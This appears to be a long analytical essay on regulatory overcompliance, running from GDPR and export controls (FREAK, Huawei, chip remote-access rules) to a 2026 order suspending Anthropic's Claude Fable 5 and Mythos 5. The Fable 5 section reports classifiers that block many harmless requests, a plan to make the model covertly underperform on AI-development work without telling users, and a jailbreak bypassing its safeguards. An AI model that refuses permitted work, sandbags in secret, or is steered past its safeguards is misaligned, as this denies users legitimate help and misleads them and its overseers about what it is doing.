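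Google started removing large numbers of low-quality apps in December 2017, five months before the GDPR took effect, so some of the missing apps were probably removed by Google. The removals explain the fall in new apps less well, unless Google also became stricter about which ones it accepted.

Many of the departures that the GDPR caused may reflect the cost of complying. Developers now had to ask permission before using people's data for targeted advertising, and to let users see, correct and delete it. A free torch app that made money by selling users' locations might no longer be profitable, and a developer who obeyed the law by closing it would not be overcomplying. The totals count such closures together with cases of overcompliance, such as when a developer feared a fine and withdrew an app that collected no personal data.

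Demirer and colleagues collected 1,730 published GDPR fines. A quarter were under €2,000 and fell on small businesses, while one against Meta was €1.2 billion. Small developers had little risk of a ruinous fine, but they couldn't assume that regulators would ignore them.

### Who bears the cost

Firms may overcomply when a restriction burdens outsiders and undercomply when obeying would burden the firms themselves, which could explain these mixed results. The threshold model predicts the first part of this hypothesis. The table compares the hypothesis with what firms did.

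| Decision | Who mainly bears the cost | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a file after a doubtful copyright notice | The uploader | Too many removals | Most services remove when unsure |
| The same decision on a site with loyal users | The site, if users leave | Fewer removals | These sites question more notices |
| Making it easy to complain about hate speech | The network | Too little effort | Facebook kept its form away from posts |
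| Making it easy to refuse tracking | The website | Too little effort | Many sites made refusal difficult |
| Removing a post after a NetzDG complaint | The person who posted it | Too many removals | Networks rejected most complaints |
| Storing less personal data | The firm | Too little deletion | Storage fell by 26 percent |

Copyright services offer the most useful comparison because they all work under the same statute. Services with loyal user communities were more willing to question or reject a notice, and several said that members would leave if the service removed their lawful work. Many of these services also received few notices, which left them less to check, so loyalty may not explain the whole difference. The Indian news site that defended its own article but deleted readers' comments fits the same pattern.

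Consent banners are an example of undercompliance. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, but for years many websites let visitors accept tracking with one click and made them search through a second screen to refuse it. An equally prominent button for refusing would have cost the sites advertising revenue. Many firms were also slow to comply. In a survey that Demirer and colleagues cite, only 10 percent of firms expected to be ready before the law took effect, although firms had two years to prepare.

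The NetzDG complaints do not fit this pattern, because the networks kept 82 percent of what users reported even though removing a post mainly hurts the person who wrote it. Removals may have hurt the networks more than it seems, since the networks sell advertising next to users' posts and need people to keep writing them. The law also punished only systematic failures, so a network risked little by wrongly keeping a single post.

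Data storage is hard to classify because a firm that deletes data loses the use of it but saves the cost of protecting it and answering customers' requests about it. Firms probably deleted their least useful data first, which would have cost them little. If so, the fall in storage is compatible with the hypothesis but does not support it.

The chance of getting caught could explain several of the same results. A copyright owner who sends a notice will check whether the file disappears, whereas a visitor who can't find the button to refuse tracking usually gives up. Websites' lasting caution about advertising vendors also fits, because regulators were watching those vendors. Facebook's complaint form fits less well, since any regulator could see where the form was.

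The two explanations lead to different predictions about AI developers. If the cost to the firm matters most, a developer would refuse doubtful requests from free users more readily than the same requests from a large business that could move its contract to a competitor. If detection matters most, it would refuse more readily wherever regulators or journalists are likely to test its model, whoever is asking.

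## Export control histories from encryption to Huawei

Export controls give firms strong reasons to be cautious. A wilful violation of US export law can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison, so both employees and shareholders are at risk. The controls cover knowledge as well as goods, and firms often find it hard to tell when they have exported knowledge.

### Weak encryption for foreigners

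In the early 1990s US law classed strong encryption as a munition. American firms could sell it at home, but could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were short, usually at most 40 bits for the key that encrypts the data and 512 bits for the RSA keys that two computers use to agree on it. Each extra bit in the data key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and the 128-bit keys that Americans could use have about 300 trillion trillion times as many.

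The browser company Netscape therefore made a 128-bit edition for Americans and a 40-bit edition for everyone else. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message encrypted with the 40-bit edition in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

The restriction also affected Americans, although the law did not require it. Netscape asked people to show that they were in the United States or Canada before downloading the strong edition, and many Americans took the weak one to avoid the trouble. Other companies sold only a weak version everywhere, because building and supporting a second version cost more. In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the US National Research Council warned that export controls were making strong encryption scarcer at home. These firms restricted more than the law required, but mostly to save money,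 so this isn't overcompliance by the narrower definition.

In January 2000 the government let firms export most encryption products with keys of any length after a technical review. But web servers and browsers still contained the code for the short keys. Servers kept accepting short keys so that old foreign browsers could connect, and few administrators thought to turn this off.

In March 2015 researchers in France, Spain and the United States announced FREAK, an attack that used this leftover code. When a browser asks a server for a secure connection, an attacker between them changes the request to ask for a 512-bit "export" key, which the server sends. The browser should reject this key because it never asked for it, but a bug made several widely used browsers accept it. The attacker can then work out the matching private key and read or change the traffic between browser and server. Working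 out the key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing at the time. Many servers kept the same short key for weeks, so one calculation could expose many visitors.

Logjam followed in May. It exploited a similar downgrade in Diffie–Hellman, another method of agreeing on keys. The fault was in the protocol, not in the browser. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) reported that 82 percent of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of preparation for that prime, an attacker could break each connection in about a minute. In 2016, a third attack, DROWN, used the 40-bit keys in an obsolete protocol.

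| Attack | Leftover it used | Exposed among the top million sites | Exposed among all sites with certificates that browsers trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK (2015) | 512-bit RSA keys | 9.6% | 36.7% |
| Logjam (2015) | 512-bit Diffie–Hellman | 8.4% | 3.4% |
| DROWN (2016) | 40-bit keys | 25% | 22% |

The sites exposed to FREAK included those of the White House and the National Security Agency (NSA), which had supported the limits in the 1990s. These shares count all vulnerable sites, whether or not anyone attacked them. To exploit FREAK, an attacker also needed a visitor with a faulty browser and control of part of the connection.

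FREAK came mainly from a blunt rule, the key limit, and from the industry's failure to remove old code for 15 years after the limit ended. Firms knew that the limit was 40 bits, and a clearer text would not have made the exported keys any longer. The law was vaguer about the internet. When Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP spread abroad online, prosecutors investigated him for three years over whether he had "exported" it, then dropped the case in 1996 without charges.

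### Tools for breaking into computers

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states that agree on lists of sensitive goods, which each state then controls under its own law. In December 2013 it added items related to "intrusion software", after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The definition covers software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and then either takes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. The states agreed to control the systems that create, deliver or operate such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

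Security researchers objected that this definition also describes their ordinary work. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's router. To prove the flaw is real, she writes a short program that uses it to take over the router, then emails the program to the manufacturer with an explanation. The program fits the definition, and her explanation could count as technology for developing it.

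The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a draft American version in May 2015. The draft would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, and BIS would by default have refused licences for products that could use flaws unknown to the software's maker. BIS tried to reassure researchers that they would not need a licence to report a flaw, but said they might need one to share information on how to build a working attack. Google replied that it would need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences, partly because its engineers discuss flaws across borders. More than 250 people and organisations commented, most of them critically.

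The draft never took effect, so these objections are predictions. The best-known change in a firm's behaviour happened under Japanese law, which already included the controls. Hewlett-Packard (HP) had long sponsored Pwn2Own, a contest that awards hackers prizes for breaking into phones and browsers, and passed the flaws to the manufacturers. In September 2015 it withdrew from that November's contest in Tokyo, citing the difficulty of getting import and export licences in real time. The organiser, Dragos Ruiu, told the news site Ars Technica that HP's lawyers had spent more than $1 million studying the rules.

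HP may have read the rules correctly. A foreign contestant who hands an attack to an American company in Tokyo is plausibly exporting controlled technology, and nobody can apply for a licence months ahead for an attack that the organisers haven't seen. If HP was right, the contest was lost because the rule was broad. If a Japanese official would have said that no licence was necessary, HP overcomplied. The size of the legal bill suggests that HP's lawyers could not easily tell which was the case.

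The contest took place without HP, on a smaller scale. Guang Gong, a Chinese researcher, showed there how a malicious web page could take over an Android phone through the Chrome browser, and Google learned of the flaw. HP's withdrawal deprived researchers of a sponsor and its prize money, but defenders still learned of at least one serious flaw. There would be no record of any flaws that researchers didn't look for because less money was on offer.

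In December 2017 the Wassenaar states reworded the controls to exempt technology exchanged to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack, and narrowed the language on systems that operate intrusion software. The United States put its version into force in March 2022, almost seven years after the first draft. It added a general permission for most cybersecurity exports, which excludes some governments and any buyer the seller knows to have harmful aims. The new wording both clarified the rule and removed harmless activity from it.

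### Huawei and the engineers' meetings

On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List. Firms need a licence to supply listed companies with any goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. The listing did not mention journals or technical committees.

Later that month the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association based in New York, told its journals that Huawei employees could no longer review or edit papers. It worried that an unpublished manuscript might contain technology, which would make sending it to a reviewer at Huawei an illegal export. Chinese scientists protested, and some resigned from IEEE editorial boards. On 2 June, a few days after the ban became public, IEEE lifted it, explaining that the Commerce Department had clarified the rules.

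IEEE's ban on Huawei reviewers is an unusually clear example of overcompliance. The export regulations do not control published information, and they already treated a manuscript as published if its author sent it to journal reviewers intending to make it public. IEEE reversed the ban once officials told it what the law meant, although the listing, the reviewers and the manuscripts had not changed, which suggests that uncertainty about the law had caused the ban. The protests may have made IEEE ask officials sooner, but they could not have removed a legal risk. The ban could do little for security, since Huawei could read the same papers once they appeared.

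Standards meetings posed a harder problem. Engineers from rival companies meet to agree on how, for example, a phone connects to a 5G mast. If an American engineer explains her company's proposal with Huawei's staff in the room, she may be releasing technology to a listed company. A temporary licence at first covered work on 5G standards, but in August 2019 the Commerce Department dropped that part and issued an opinion that the ordinary rules applied. Each company then had to decide whether a given discussion was public enough to be exempt. Some standards bodies, including the one for mobile phones, publish their documents openly and so had a good argument that their discussions were exempt, but others work in private.

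Some American companies told their engineers to stay silent in standards meetings or leave them, while Huawei's engineers stayed. In April 2020, several US senators complained to the administration that confusion over the export rules was reducing US influence over 5G. Standards determine how networks encrypt calls and check a phone's identity, so a government worried about Huawei had reason to want American engineers to take part. But there is little sign that any particular standard became less secure while they were silent or absent.

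The Commerce Department responded in June 2020 with a rule that let companies share less sensitive technology with Huawei without a licence to develop or revise a standard. Of the four cases here, Huawei's listing is the clearest in which guidance resolved an ambiguity, though the guidance on standards took 13 months and was incomplete. The rule covered only Huawei and its affiliates, so companies still had to worry if another listed firm sent an engineer. In September 2022, the department extended the permission to all listed companies and to some software. Because the 2020 rule also allowed some exchanges that might have needed a licence before, IEEE's reversal is better evidence of what clarification can do by itself.

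### Renting chips from abroad

In November 2026, five months after the order against Anthropic, the US government extended its controls on AI chips from shipment to remote use. Chinese companies could not freely buy the best American chips, so they rented them in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere, which was generally lawful. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export rules.

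In the year before the new rule, ambiguity gave firms room to comply too little. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce a rule on chip exports from the last days of the Biden administration. That left it unclear whether Chinese-owned companies outside China still needed a licence for chips, as an older rule had required. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement had applied all along. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped in the meantime. Chip sellers had a reason to prefer the lenient reading because they could make money from the orders, whereas IEEE earned nothing from letting Huawei employees review papers.

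The May guidance created a new ambiguity. It let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using the chips they already had until further notice, but Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that it did not define the term.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, three days after BIS filed it for public inspection. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume of computing power", directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop shows its visitors, are exempt. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia,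 Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the seller meets reporting requirements.

### What "significant" leaves open

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold, and fewer of the newer chips. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, calls the threshold low and says it covers almost any AI data centre.

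The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents Chinese customers 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Singapore. Each site provides about 6.3 million units, well below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 12.6 million and the operator needs a licence. Cloud companies routinely connect their sites so that one can take over when another fails, and it is unclear how much of this makes them a unified whole. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest, and lists how to add sites together as a key issue for comments to BIS. The operator in the example could also stop renting to Chinese customers at one of its two sites.

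Customers' identities raise further doubts. The operator in Johor may rent chips to a Singaporean reseller whose customers include Chinese firms, and the rule covers indirect access. BIS expects "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership. Similar checks led banks to drop small foreign customers, but a customer who rents thousands of chips brings in enough revenue to pay for them.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators who relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 may now doubt whether following official advice protects them, and stay further from anything the rule might prohibit. They may also be unsure whom to ask about the rule, because BIS (2026) stated in its press release that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and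 the National Security Council, although BIS has to administer it.

### The first weeks

A week after the rule took effect, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Shipments to most buyers there now require a licence, so stopping them until a licence is granted simply complies with the rule. The halt goes beyond the rule only if it also stopped deliveries to American-owned data centres that qualify for the exemption, and the report does not make clear whether it did.

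Nvidia's suspension does not cover Brazil, although the same licence requirement applies there. Nvidia may have had few orders to stop in Brazil, or it may have been reacting to more than the text of the rule. US and Singaporean authorities were already investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia, over the possible diversion of chips to China. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) describes the suspension as temporary, which would fit a company working out its paperwork. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) reports that one executive told the *Financial Times* there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence.

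Nvidia also said it would stop supplying its H200 chip to China, although it could have sold the chip there with a licence, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *NVIDIA приостановила поставки ИИ-серверов в Юго-Восточную Азию* (2026). Declining business that a licence would permit looks more like overcompliance than the halt in South-East Asia does. But weak demand, or a belief that the licence would never come, would explain the decision equally well.

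Radar Digital's *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says* (2026) reports that banks also suspended $500 million of credit for a data centre project linked to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommender systems, which the rule exempts, and it also trains AI models, which the rule is meant to hinder. If the project was for recommendations, the banks withheld credit from a use that remains lawful. They may simply have doubted that a borrower in such an uncertain position could repay them. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Malaysia, expects the same trouble for other projects that rely on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) also quotes an unnamed former project manager who thinks that up to half of the capacity already signed for in South-East Asia may never appear.

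The research firm SemiAnalysis gives the largest figure, $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The government presumably wanted much of that, because the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of chips. Finding overcompliance would require separating out the customers the rule doesn't restrict, such as small Chinese renters, companies running exempt recommender systems and companies from third countries. None of these early reports identifies a cloud company that has cut off such customers. There will be better evidence once operators decide which customers to keep after the 90-day period ends on 17 February 2027.

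One early response, from a government rather than a firm, went further than the American measure that prompted it. On 24 November the United States added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia then advised its data centres not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with any services. Leasing empty space is not, on its face, an export of American technology. Malaysia had its own reason for caution, since under the new chip rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter controls.

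The effect on security is still unknown. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train models inside China and use foreign data centres only to run them. It also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have already reached China, and a rule on renting does not affect those chips.

### Controls that worked

Writers on export control remember FREAK and the IEEE ban because they were embarrassing. BIS handles tens of thousands of licence applications a year, and a firm that applies, gets its licence and ships its goods makes no news. Four well-known cases therefore cannot show how often firms overcomply. Some overcompliance also goes unreported, such as when a company decides not to hire a foreign engineer or enter a market.

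Some of these controls also hurt their intended targets. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, after the United States tightened the restrictions to stop foreign factories from making advanced chips for it with American tools. Part of the fall came from the sale of its budget phone brand, Honor, which Huawei sold because the restrictions had cut off its supply of parts. In 2023 it released a phone with an advanced chip made in China, so the controls delayed the company without stopping it.

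Authorities used the spyware controls against some of the companies that had prompted them. Italy withdrew the general export licence of the spyware maker Hacking Team in 2016. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence. Neither case depended on restricting people who report flaws, which suggests that the 2017 exemptions did little to weaken the controls.

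The limits on encryption exports are the hardest to judge, because any benefit came from messages that American intelligence agencies could read and have not disclosed. Weak keys in popular software probably exposed many foreign users who never thought about encryption. Those who wanted stronger encryption could turn to foreign products. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 of them used strong methods.

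## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

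The shutdown went further than the text of the order, but Anthropic had no narrower way to obey that evening. The order doesn't explain all of Fable 5's refusals, because the model blocked many harmless requests from its first day.

### The launch and the safety margin

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with safety classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. It released Mythos 5, which did not have the cybersecurity restrictions, only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Those members had been using an earlier version, Mythos Preview, since April.

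When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a weaker model answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. At launch the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, and fallbacks happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. The rate varied widely between users because most questions about biology and chemistry triggered a fallback, so a biologist might have seen far more of them than a novelist.

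The cybersecurity classifiers sort requests into four groups, which Anthropic described after the model's return.

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Hired break-in tests, writing working attacks | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large share |
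| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, studying logs after an attack | Allow, though some will be blocked by mistake |

The safety margin lies mostly in the low-risk group. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger. A request for ransomware scores 95, a scan of a company's public web servers 45, and help with a crashing spreadsheet 5. A criminal who disguises his request well might bring its score down to 55, which gets through if the classifier blocks only scores above 60. Lowering the threshold to 40 creates a safety margin from 40 to 60. This blocks the disguised request, but also the server scan, which was probably harmless.

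Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. To offer the model's other abilities widely, the company accepted that it would block more harmless requests. In its launch announcement, Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and gave speed as one reason, since better classifiers would have taken longer to build.

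Another restriction at launch applied to developing advanced AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's plan to make Fable 5 less effective at this work without telling the user. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, and reversed it within 48 hours.

Anthropic set these restrictions before the order existed, so they cannot have been a response to it. The company may still have had the government in mind, since it had spent weeks working with officials on AI security policy. But its stated reasons, preventing misuse and releasing the model sooner, are enough to explain a wide margin.

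### The order of 12 June

On 2 June, a week before the launch, President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI. It told federal agencies to set up a voluntary system under which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release (S&P Global, 2026). Developers and officials would also choose "trusted partners" to receive early access. The order did not require developers to ask permission before a release. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that it disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models".

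On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials that his company's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of using prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Officials then held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's employees. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*.

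The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A person familiar with the company told Fortune nobody had previously warned it of a threat to national security. White House officials told Politico they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. Both accounts could be accurate if the earlier calls concerned the bypass but no official mentioned a legal order. Anthropic would then have known the government was worried but could not have prepared for a rule based on nationality.

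On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What counted as an export

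The letter required a licence to export the two models, but it is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A person who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers someone else would need to run it, stay on servers that Anthropic controls.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out three things the government might have been controlling. Controls on the weights fit existing law best, but they would affect only foreign employees who work with them, not ordinary users. There is also a case for controls on dangerous answers, because export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. Controls on all use of the model are the hardest to justify. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests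 that many members thought the law did not already cover it.

Rozenshtein wrote this the day before Bloomberg published the letter, but the published text did not settle the matter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter named the models, not particular answers. The deemed-export rule covers a foreign user inside the United States only if Anthropic "releases" technology to her, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. The bureau's earlier advice on cloud computing supports the same reading.

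The government could reply that a foreign company can learn to copy a model by sending it huge numbers of questions. But that probably shouldn't make access to the model a release, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it with enough work. A company called Legion Legaltech made similar arguments when it challenged the order in court on 23 June.

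The letter was also odd in citing a regulation on military-intelligence users in specific countries, including Russia and China, while covering people from every foreign country. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought it so badly drafted that "it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all" (an API lets other companies' software use a model).

The plausible readings range from a ban on giving foreign employees the weights to a ban on answering any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could have kept serving the public under the most lenient reading. Even under the strictest, it would have had to cut off every foreign user but could still have served American citizens and permanent residents.

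### Whether the shutdown was overcompliance

Anthropic cut off Americans too, although even the strict reading of the order did not cover them. It did this to be sure of obeying an order that carried criminal penalties, which fits the definition of overcompliance. A developer overcomplies in the same way if it switches off a flaw-finding tool for everyone because it can't see who owns the code.

But Anthropic had no obvious alternative on the first evening. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, and blocking foreign internet addresses would not have excluded foreign nationals living in the United States. Suppose it had kept a million users with American addresses, and 3 in 100 were foreign students or workers on visas. Anthropic would then have been serving 30,000 people whom the strict reading barred. Because it would have known that such people were among its users,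 the violation could have been wilful.

This explanation becomes weaker as the days pass. In 18 days a company could start checking passports, or reopen the service to businesses that promise to give access only to American staff. Anthropic has explained why it could not verify nationality at once, but that does not show it was still unable to do so by late June. It did have good reasons to wait. Talks with the government were under way, and an identity check for so many users would be expensive to build and useless if officials lifted the order the following week.

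Anthropic may also have thought that the government wanted Americans cut off. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, as saying that officials used export law but that "their real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included". This fits officials' accounts that they first asked Anthropic to pause or withdraw the model entirely. If Swire is right, restoring access only for Americans would have complied with the government's letter but annoyed the officials who sent it.

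An official explanation was enough to end the IEEE's ban on Huawei reviewers, but one could not have brought Fable 5 back online, because the officials who could have offered a narrower reading wanted the model offline. A court might have adopted that reading, but until it ruled, Anthropic would have had to keep the models offline or risk prosecution.

The order almost certainly caused the shutdown. According to the government, Anthropic had refused an earlier request to withdraw the model. It withdrew the model within hours of receiving a legal order and restored it the day after the order ended. Few other cases allow such a clear comparison of a firm's behavior with and without a legal order.

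### The case for and against the order

Officials called the order a last resort. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said Amodei had refused the government's request to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. An unnamed official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but it could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

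Some of the best support for the government comes from Anthropic's own publications. The company had described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, so public safety depended on its safeguards. Testers had found no universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test before the launch. An official who then heard of a bypass could reasonably fear there were worse ones. A letter to one company also takes effect at once, without the months needed to write a regulation.

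Anthropic replied that the reported bypass was minor. It tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do what Fable 5 had done in the report. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also said that no developer could release a new model if one narrow bypass were enough for a recall. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

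Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, later defended the decision before a House committee. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks and that this type of letter needed no review by other departments. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts rated highly the safeguards that the order treated as inadequate, though strong safeguards can still have a serious gap. The government has not published the evaluation that Kessler described.

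The nationality rule is harder to defend than the worry behind it. A bypass works for anyone who learns it, and under the order's text an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital could not. The order reduced this risk only because Anthropic went further than the text required.

Politics may also have played a part. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection with that dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

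### What defenders lost

Two days after the order, security experts led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift it. The letter had 54 signatures at first, according to Poireault (2026) in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*, and SC Media later reported more than 100. The signatories included the head of the security firm Sophos and Zoom's chief information security officer.

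The experts argued that the models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, so attackers could use other tools while defenders had lost their best ones. Stamos told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that China was stockpiling software flaws and defenders were racing to fix them. The experts also asked for an open, scientific way to judge such risks in future.

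If other models are almost as good, attackers can easily switch to GPT-5.5, and so can a hospital's security team. The order would then have done little to stop attackers, but it would also have harmed defenders less than the letter suggests. To show a large loss, the experts would need to explain why defenders depended on these particular models more than attackers did. One good reason is that defenders must follow the law and their employers' purchasing rules, while attackers can use stolen accounts or any model they like.

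Anthropic's own tests suggest that losing Fable 5 itself made little difference to specialised security work. In its technical report on the models, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the classifiers passed those tasks to Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout the withdrawal. Programmers lost more on ordinary work such as debugging and secure coding, where the classifiers usually let Fable 5 answer.

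Mythos 5 was the greater loss for security teams because it had no such restrictions. Stokel-Walker reports that Mozilla had already used Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, to find 271 flaws that it fixed in one version of Firefox, compared with 22 security bugs it had found earlier with a weaker Claude model. Stokel-Walker also reports that Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found that Mythos could combine several minor flaws into a more serious one and test whether it worked.

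These figures predate the shutdown and measure what defenders can do with such models, not how many flaws went unfixed in June. Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview, which the order did not name, so Glasswing members lost little if they could go back to Mythos Preview. Some American members got Mythos 5 back after two weeks. The experts' warnings about harm to defenders and the government's warnings about attacks were both predictions.

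William Wright, the head of a security company, did not sign the letter. He thought the reaction in Washington suggested that the worries about bypasses were real, but he said that such a sudden cut-off "creates chaos" for companies that had started to rely on the model. A critical supplier can plan more easily for a weaker model than for one that disappears in 90 minutes.

The order also gave foreign users a reason to look for other models. Nolan reports that a British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5, and that French politicians called for AI that no other country could switch off. If those users move to models with weaker safeguards, the safeguards on Fable 5 protect fewer people. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warned that AI developers may tell the government less about their models if they think the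 information could lead to a shutdown.

### The new classifier

Before the models returned, Anthropic worked with the government to train another classifier for Fable 5. In over 99 percent of cases, it blocks the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish the size of the increase.

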